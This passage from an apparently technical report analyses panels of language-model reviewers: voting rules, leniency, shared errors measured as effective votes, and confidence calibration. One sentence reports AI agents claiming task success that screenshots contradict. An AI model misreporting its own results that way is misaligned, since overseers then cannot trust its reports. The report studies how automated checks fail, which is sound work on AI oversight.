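An attempt passes with probability *A* + *B*, so the system needs 1 / (*A* + *B*) attempts on average. If every reviewer checks every attempt, that takes *t* / (*A* + *B*) checks on average. The system can save checks by running the reviewers one after another and stopping at the first rejection. A right attempt then gets 1 + (1 − *pᵣ*) + (1 − *pᵣ*)² + … checks on average, and a wrong one gets 1 + *pₐ* + *pₐ*² + …, where each sum has *t* terms.

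| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Accepted-error rate | Attempts per accepted output | Checks if all reviewers vote | Checks if the panel stops at the first rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.70 | 5.10 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.11 | 10.57 | 7.53 |

Stopping at the first rejection leaves the accepted-error rate unchanged, because one rejection is enough to reject the output. With five reviewers, this cuts the number of checks by 29%, but the user waits longer because the reviewers work one at a time.

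When acceptance requires a unanimous vote, adding a reviewer lowers the accepted-error rate whenever reviewers approve right outputs more often than wrong ones (*pₐ* < 1 − *pᵣ*). Condorcet's condition is harder to meet. The lenient reviewers above, which pass 96% of right outputs and 75% of wrong ones, make a majority vote worse but still help under unanimity. However, it would take ten of them to cut the odds that an accepted output is wrong tenfold, and together they would reject a third of the right outputs.

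Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an answer depends on 20 steps and the system accepts each step in this way, the answer contains an error 80% of the time with one reviewer per step, 17% of the time with three, and 2% with five. This is one reason some systems require an olympiad proof to pass review five times. But adding reviewers also causes more correct steps to be rejected. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of attempts has to grow faster than the length of the task to keep the overall risk fixed.

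A system can give up after a set number of attempts and use the last output anyway. The existing formula for this case assumes a single reviewer, but the same reasoning works for five. With at most three attempts and five unanimous reviewers, about 15% of tasks reach the limit, and more than a third of the outputs left at that point are wrong. Using them would raise the share of wrong outputs from 0.1% to 5.6% and undo most of the panel's benefit. Those cases should go to a person instead.

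The formulas follow from assumptions that are only roughly true. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments with GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic, the rate of wrong answers varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so no single value of *e* described the data. In a separate test on chains of 16 linked mathematics problems, the model solved all 70 chains with an accept-or-reject check at each step, and 67 when it worked step by step without checks. The checked version also saw less of the earlier work at each step, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

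### Retrying until something passes

Retrying does not by itself change the accepted-error rate. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to be right, an accepted third attempt is as trustworthy as an accepted first one. This is true of any acceptance rule, even if the reviewers share errors.

But tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator fails 5% of the time on 80 tasks out of 100 and 80% of the time on the other 20, which is still 20% on average. In a single round, the four-of-five rule accepts 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 21% of attempts at hard ones, and the accepted-error rate is 0.8%, as before. If the system retries every rejected task until an output passes, all 20 hard tasks end up with an accepted output, and about 12% of those outputs are wrong. The overall accepted-error rate triples to 2.5%, because the retries lead to accepted outputs for hard tasks that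 the first round had mostly rejected.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this problem when researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The exercises' own tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests then showed which accepted solutions were correct. The accepted solutions of weaker models failed this larger set more often. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. For the weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt.

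The share of false acceptances also grew with the number of attempts, since most tasks were either easy or very hard and the later attempts went to the hard ones. The growth was steep for some models and gradual for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also calculated the best limit on attempts when the penalty for a wrong solution is four times the benefit of a right one. For all four Llama models in the comparison, the limit was five or fewer, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. These models are old now, and the study used tests rather than a panel, but the ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes passes wrong work.

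Model reviewers make more errors on hard tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both generators and reviewers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and found that reviewers were less likely to recognise a right answer when the problem was hard. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one model reviewer rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Right attempts are rare on a hard task, and the panel is also more likely to reject them, so there are more rounds in which a wrong attempt can pass.

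Zhou and colleagues also found that reviewers catch a weak generator's mistakes more easily than a strong one's. After a GPT-4o reviewer had filtered the answers, the gap between a small Gemma model and a larger one shrank by 75.7%. A weak generator can still have more errors among its accepted answers, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because it makes more mistakes to begin with and the accepted-error rate depends on both *e* and *pₐ*. Their study also checked solutions with tests, whose gaps stayed the same on every attempt, instead of a model reviewer.

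### Lenient reviewers and the minority veto

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how voting rules work when most of the panel is too agreeable. They had 14 language models write line-by-line feedback explaining the mistakes in 366 Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those sets took about 200 hours. Roughly 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, because it was incorrect or referred to code that the student had not written.

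Most of the reviewers approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but approved the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Overall accuracy was a poor measure of how well reviewers caught invalid feedback, since a reviewer that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each generator's feedback was valid, and scored each method by its largest error across the six labelled generators. The worst single reviewer was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority rule, which required eight approvals out of 14, was still off by 14.8 points. Much of this error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were unusable, usually because a model had not followed the required format. The rule in effect counted these missing votes as rejections.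 After the researchers repaired most of them, the majority rule's error fell to 4.8 points. The best voting rule, a veto by four of the 14 reviewers, was off by 2.8 points. Missing votes hardly affected it because it counts only actual objections. Anyone who sets up a panel has to decide how to treat missing votes, because "at least 11 approvals" and "fewer than four objections" are the same rule only when all 14 reviewers answer.

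The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Used as a filter, it modestly lowers the share of feedback that is invalid, from 7.5% to about 5.5%, and nearly two thirds of what it rejects is valid. Its estimates of quality are close partly because the valid feedback it rejects, about 4% of all feedback, roughly offsets the invalid feedback it accepts, about 5%.

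The veto also did much worse than it would have with independent votes. If 14 independent reviewers each caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, a four-vote veto would catch 48% of it, and only 2% would get past all the reviewers. In the experiment, at least 26% got past all 14, and no voting rule could have caught that feedback.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines fact-checking when the evidence for a claim conflicts and a reviewer should report the conflict instead of ruling the claim true or false. A panel of three models wrongly took a side on 27 such claims, even though "conflicting" was a permitted answer. In 13 of these cases, two reviewers outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. The reviewers were unanimous in the other 14. Letting any one reviewer veto a ruling could have prevented the 13 split errors, but it would also have left more claims undecided.

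Jain and colleagues got better estimates by correcting for the leniency directly. In this report's notation, a reviewer should approve a share of outputs equal to

(1 − *e*)(1 − *pᵣ*) + *e* *pₐ*.

If you know a reviewer's two error rates and count its approvals, you can solve for *e*, the generator's error rate. In the worked example, a reviewer approves 78% of outputs, which gives an *e* of 20%. The estimate is more sensitive to small errors when reviewers are lenient. If they approve 96% of valid and 75% of invalid outputs, an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of *e* by almost five points. The researchers therefore fitted all 14 generators and all 14 reviewers together, estimating 42 unknown rates from 196 approval counts and using the human labels to constrain the fit.

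Without labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made the correction as accurate as the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error on the sixth to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a reviewer's error rates are the same for every generator, which Zhou and colleagues' results contradict, though it worked well enough on these six. It also estimates only how good a generator is on average, not whether a particular piece of feedback to a student is right, so it does not replace a rule for accepting or rejecting single outputs.

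### Are newer reviewers still lenient?

The 14 reviewers in that experiment are older models, and studies from 2026 show more mixed results. Leniency is still common. In *SLMJury* (2026), false acceptances made up 60–65% of the errors of the three best small reviewers. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one overall and about two to one for the strongest reviewers. The strongest reviewers often accepted an agent's claim of success when the screenshots contradicted it. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested models that compare a chart with the code meant to draw it. One model accepted 98.1% of the good charts and rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones.

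Other recent reviewers are too strict. Of the seven models in Shu's experiment, six rejected more programs than were actually faulty, and one rejected 52.6% although fewer than 20% were faulty. On 4–3 votes, the panel rejected 33.7% of the correct programs, compared with 7.5% on clearer votes. It was also too lenient, passing 53.6% of the faulty programs on the close votes and 39.1% on the others. Farrag's reviewers, by contrast, made few errors of either kind on short programs. Fox and colleagues made one model's prompt more lenient and found that the instruction can matter as much as the model.

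Models seem to lean strongly towards rejection when they write a checking program instead of giving an opinion. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. These programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. Giving each program a veto would make little sense, because even if each accepted 70% of valid solutions, three independent programs would all accept only about 34% of them.

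## Errors that reviewers share

In the shop case, four of the five reviewers overlooked the possibility of a shop with exactly 40 products, although none of them had seen another's verdict. Perhaps each one tried the 43 products from the bug report, got five pages and tried no other number. Blind review stops reviewers from copying each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistake independently.

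Reviewers make the same errors for several reasons. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so different models can learn the same misconception. Some faults are hard for any reviewer to notice. Reviewers also get the same instructions, which Fox and colleagues blamed when their panel dismissed real errors in medical notes. Finally, reviewers lack the same information. If the developer mentioned the advertisement after the last product only in the conversation, which blind reviewers don't see, all five might wrongly reject the fix.

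### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers ran into the problem of shared errors with N-version programming, which relies on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people working alone on a hard problem still make the same mistakes, for instance with boundary cases.

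Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted.

Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given each program's failure rate, only about 126 such tests would be expected if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

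In Knight and Leveson's examples, the isolated faults were slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a value, while the shared faults came from misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them.

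The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

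### When some errors are more convincing than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing but the task. For each input, they considered the proportion of all programs people might write that would fail on it. Separately written programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

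They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

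The same reasoning works for reviewers. Let *Vᵢ* be the probability that a reviewer passes wrong output *i*. If *t* reviewers judge that output separately, all of them pass it with probability *Vᵢ*ᵗ. Across all wrong outputs, the probability is the average of these powers:

P(all *t* reviewers pass a wrong output) = E[*V*ᵗ].

The formula for independent votes, which Zhao and colleagues use, takes the average first and then raises it to a power, giving (E[*V*])ᵗ. For two reviewers, the difference between the two is the variance of *V*:

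E[*V*²] = (E[*V*])² + Var(*V*).

When similar reviewers must all approve an output, the formula that assumes independent errors gives the lowest possible share of wrong outputs that pass, because variance is never negative. That share rises as wrong outputs vary more in how convincing they are.

In the earlier example, the generator gets 20% of its outputs wrong, and each reviewer passes 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. If the same fifth of the wrong outputs gets past every reviewer, and each of the others has a 0.125 probability of passing each reviewer, the average false acceptance rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so testing any single reviewer would not reveal the difference. The results below assume that reviewers make their false rejections independently and that all must approve an output.

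| Reviewers | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted-error rate | Accepted-error rate if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 21.3% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 20.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 20.0% | 12.5% | below 0.001% |

Two reviewers catch most of the wrong outputs that any reviewer can catch. Additional reviewers mainly reject correct outputs, so a growing share of the outputs the panel accepts are wrong. Five reviewers are slightly worse than one, and ten are much worse.

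In general, adding a reviewer to a panel that must be unanimous helps only if the new reviewer is less likely to pass a wrong output that all the others passed than to pass a right one. The third reviewer in the example does not help, because it passes 94.9% of the wrong outputs that the first two passed but only 90% of the right outputs.

Shared errors also change which voting rule is best. With independent votes, requiring all five reviewers to approve gave a far lower error rate among accepted outputs than requiring a majority. With the shared errors here, that rate is 5.1% for a three-of-five majority and 7.8% for unanimity, because the majority rule accepts nearly all the correct outputs. No rule that accepts unanimously approved outputs can get below 4.8%, because every reviewer approves the most convincing wrong outputs.

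The rise in the table depends on false rejections being independent. If every reviewer rejected the same 10% of right outputs, adding reviewers would not reject any more of them, and the accepted-error rate would settle at 5.3% instead of rising. The size of the blind spot is also invented, but it is plausible. In Jain and colleagues' study, at least 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 reviewers.

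Eckhardt and Lee worked through hypothetical cases in which programs decide by majority vote. In one, it took 17 programs to reach the failure rate that five would reach if their failures were independent. In another, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose as more were added. This happens when more than half of all possible programs would fail on some inputs, because adding programs then makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely.

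Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. For reviewers, this means that each kind of model has its own set of convincing errors. If *V* applies to one kind and *W* to another, a pair with one reviewer of each kind passes a wrong output with probability

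E[*VW*] = E[*V*] E[*W*] + Cov(*V*, *W*).

A mixed panel can do better than a panel of independent reviewers, but only if its members' blind spots are in different places. This is possible because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that each kind of reviewer has a blind spot covering a fifth of the wrong outputs, as before, but that the two blind spots don't overlap. A pair with one reviewer of each kind then passes only 5.9% of wrong outputs, and its accepted-error rate is 1.8%, compared with 2.7% for two independent reviewers and 6.2% for two of the same kind.

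### Effective votes

The usual measure of overlap between two reviewers' errors is the *phi coefficient*, a correlation for yes-or-no data. Mark each case 1 if a reviewer got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. If two reviewers have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and both are wrong on a share *b* of the cases, then

φ = (*b* − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Phi is 0 if two reviewers are wrong together as often as they would be by chance, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the blind-spot example, two reviewers both pass 21.25% of wrong outputs, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, so phi on wrong outputs is (0.2125 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.58.

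Phi can be turned into an *effective number of votes*, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. If *k* votes have the same variance σ² and an average correlation φ, the variance of their mean is (σ² / *k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). The mean of *n* independent votes has variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With a φ of 0.58, five reviewers count as 1.5 independent votes and ten as 1.6. The number of independent votes stays below 1/φ, about 1.7, however many reviewers join the panel.

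### Kohli's nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli showed nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer. The average correlation (φ) between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

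Kohli repeated the experiment on three other sets of 1,000 cases. The last column of the table shows how often a majority would have been right if the models had kept their individual error rates but voted independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
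| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, the panel scored 22 points below what independent voting would have achieved, and did about as well as its best member. On the other three tasks it did worse than its best member, though identifying that model in advance would require labelled cases.

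Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their votes had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would have been expected from independent votes.

Five models supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. Removing any one of six particular models raised the panel's accuracy. Rewording the question, reversing the label order and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

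More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Kohli also tried weighting votes by each model's accuracy on labelled cases. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any task. Weights that also accounted for correlation closed 20.6% of the gap when models chose between two answers, but lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2% when they chose between explanations.

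### What the effective number leaves out

Many of Kohli's sentence pairs have no clear answer. On 22 of the 51 pairs that every model got "wrong", fewer than half of the people had chosen the official label. So some of the shared errors are differences of opinion, and the panel's unanimous answers may be more than 90.9% reliable. But contested labels don't explain the low number of effective votes. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 effective votes, and the number was lowest on the task of choosing the better answer, which has fixed labels.

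Phi also includes errors that reviewers share only because some cases are hard. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels independently at random from the hundred for each case. On the first task, the ten labels still counted as only 5.8 independent votes, because people disagree much more about some cases than others. An effective number of votes well below the panel's size therefore doesn't prove that its members learned the same misconceptions.

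To separate the two causes, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed, and shuffled each model's errors within each group. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. Difficulty for models might explain more, because models can find different pairs hard. The cause affects the remedy, since replacing a reviewer helps if only certain models share the misconception but does little if the fault is hard for all of them.

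Leniency can also produce a high φ. The lenient reviewers from the previous section pass 75% of wrong outputs and reject 4% of right ones. If half the outputs are wrong, and the reviewers' votes are independent among the wrong outputs and among the right ones, φ over all outputs is still 0.53 because almost all the errors fall on wrong outputs. Five reviewers then seem to be worth 1.6 votes. Anyone testing a panel should therefore calculate φ separately for wrong and right outputs. Kohli's result holds in a similar check, with between 1.85 and 2.40 effective votes within each of the three correct labels.

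Even a φ measured only on wrong outputs doesn't show whether a larger panel will help. In a variant of the blind-spot example, 42% of wrong outputs each have a 71% chance of fooling any given reviewer, and the rest fool nobody. The average false acceptance rate is still 0.3 and φ is still 0.58, but five unanimous reviewers now pass 7.6% of wrong outputs instead of 20%, and the accepted-error rate falls to 3.1%. With ten reviewers it falls to 1.0%, compared with 12.5% in the original example. The two cases differ in how many wrong outputs fool every reviewer, and the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine that number.

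It is better to count directly how many known wrong outputs the whole panel passes. Measuring very low error rates this way takes more examples than anyone can collect. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the same objection to N-version programming, arguing that experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail.

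### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions can also reveal shared misconceptions, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

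Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, possibly because better models no longer make careless mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from questions with a tempting wrong answer. This would fit the 27 programs, where the shared faults were misunderstandings that had survived testing.

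Different companies may sell the same model. One model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages don't apply directly to a panel that approves or rejects. With only two possible verdicts, two reviewers that are both wrong always agree, and the leaderboard figures don't measure how often both are wrong. The figures are more relevant to comparing a reviewer with the generator, because a reviewer that would have made the generator's mistake is likely to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, the marking overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

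Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this effect with a statistic called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both give the right answer 81% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, for a total agreement of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 95% of questions, CAPA is (0.95 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.73. Two independent models score 0, and two identical ones can score up to 1.

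Phi counts two different wrong answers as a shared error, but CAPA counts them as a disagreement. CAPA can also use the probabilities the models give each option. It then treats two models as almost alike if one gives an answer 51% and the other gives it 49%, even though their first choices differ.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this held after the researchers controlled for the answering models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Leaving the generator off the panel is therefore not enough if a reviewer makes similar mistakes. The researchers also found that models' mistakes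 become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may be worse with today's models than with the ones they tested.

### The case for mixed panels

Verga and colleagues provided the early evidence for mixing models with PoLL, a panel they proposed in 2024. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli thinks this is consistent with the nine-model panel's loss to a single judge, because PoLL was compared with the average judge and the nine models with the best one. A panel can easily beat its average member by cancelling out individual quirks, even if the members share many errors.

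A larger panel did beat its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 reviewers check whether the text of 12,726 product listings supported a stated detail, such as a silver finish. The reviewers were seven models from different companies, each given three sets of instructions. The average φ was 0.36, so the 21 reviewers were worth about 2.6 independent votes, not many more than Kohli's nine reviewers were worth. But the majority was right 95.2% of the time, while the best single reviewer was right 92.1% of the time.

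Part of this lead may come from the labels. For 88.9% of the listings, the researchers accepted the original label without human review because the panel agreed with it, so the panel was automatically scored as correct on those cases. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong. Weighted for how often the panel was unanimous, this implies that about 2% of all the labels in the collection wrongly favour the panel. The expert found no mistakes among 100 unanimous verdicts, a much better result than in Kohli's experiment. Those verdicts also matched a label from a separate source, and whether a text mentions a silver finish is a more definite question than whether one sentence implies another.

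The listings show more clearly that changing the model helps more than changing the instructions. The average φ was 0.53 between two sets of instructions for the same model and 0.34 between different models. At those values, five runs of one model are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and five different models to 2.1. Three models with one set of instructions each were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with all three sets was right 89.9% of the time. Both panels had three reviewers, so panel size doesn't explain the 1.9-point difference.

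Kohli found a smaller difference between same-company pairs (0.436) and different-company pairs (0.389). There were only two same-company pairs, and each contained two different models, which are less alike than one model with two prompts. The three pairs with the highest φ each combined models from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.603. The lowest value, 0.161, was between Gemini and one of the Llama models. Someone choosing a panel would do better to measure error overlap on their own work than to rely on company names.

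Mixing models can also bring in weak reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one was right.

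Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's poor result to shared errors. These explain why the panel was not nearly perfect, since a majority of these models would have been right about 98% of the time if their votes had been independent. But the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and giving them equal votes must have helped to pull the majority below the best model. Some of the hardest questions also relied on a document that none of the models had been given, or on a ruling issued after their training. No choice of models would have fixed the errors on those questions, though supplying the document could have.

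If replacing reviewers isn't practical, the people running the panel can try to correct for biases the reviewers share. CARE, a method that Jitian Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats the judges' scores as a mixture of the answer's real quality and hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and tries to separate them. By Kohli's account, it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%. Kohli did not test CARE but expects it to have the same limit as other methods, because judges from different companies overlap almost as much as judges from the same company. CARE can't help with an error that every reviewer misses, since five approvals of a wrong output look the same as five approvals of a right one.

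The measured gains from remedies for shared errors are modest. Using different models instead of different prompts gained about two points on product listings. Using labelled cases to choose the best single reviewer would have beaten the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of Kohli's four tasks and by 6.2 points on the legal questions. The benefit of a second model is harder to isolate when the models differ in strength, as they did in Song's pairs of reviewers.

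Evidence from outside the panel can catch errors that every model shares. Shu's panel became more accurate when tests decided the closest votes. Tests used only on close votes would miss a fault that every reviewer overlooked, so some unanimous approvals need testing too. Knight and Leveson recommended studying the faults that separate programs share, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make the programs different. For the shop, this would mean noticing that reviewers tend to miss boundary cases, then always running the program with 40 products.

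## Where confidence scores come from and what they can tell

In the shop case, a reviewer that tried ten different product counts and one that barely read the code would each count as one approval. A confidence score might distinguish them. The score can be a number the reviewer states, a probability read from inside the model, or a measure of how often several runs agree. Much of the research concerns models' confidence in their own answers, so some of it applies to reviewers only by analogy.

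### Calibration and discrimination

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. It *discriminates* if right answers score higher than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a score can be calibrated without discriminating. A model that always reports its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get identical scores.

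The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, which groups cases with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's average score and the share of its cases that are right. The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right case scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

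Suppose a panel approves 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and two methods score them.

| Method | Score given | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 69 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 11 | 19 |

The flat method has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5. A gate at 80% accepts everything, including the 20 wrong outputs, and a gate at 81% accepts nothing. The overconfident method has a calibration error of 18 percentage points, because only 37% of the outputs it scores at 95% are right. A gate at 80% also accepts everything, but the AUROC is 0.91, and a gate at 97% accepts 70 outputs with only one error. Finding that threshold requires labelled cases.

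The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), mixes the two properties. Lower is better, and here the useless method wins, by 0.16 to 0.18. A decomposition from weather forecasting shows why:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error in this formula uses squared gaps. *Resolution* measures how far each score group's accuracy is from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The flat method's Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and the overconfident method's is 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.18. Replacing the overconfident method's scores of 99% and 95% with the observed accuracies of 98.6% and 36.7% removes its calibration error and lowers its Brier score to 0.08. Relabelling can't improve the flat method's score, because its calibration error is already zero and it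 has no resolution.

### A number the reviewer states

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, and some strong models do this well. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each answer. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

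Models also tend to give round numbers, which leaves few places to set a threshold. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.4% of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. The reasoning models' scores also followed their actual chance of being right much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

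A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on the question format. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, models earned one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. The three measures barely correlated. Of 15,000 numerical scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 26.8% of those cases the model chose to pass, even though a model with a real 90% chance of being right would gain 0.7 points on average by answering.

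Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got much better results from two model families on 100 trivia questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Even so, rewording the request for a score, without changing its meaning or the answer being scored, changed 4–9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8. A threshold fitted with one prompt may therefore not suit another.

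### Token probabilities and separate judging calls

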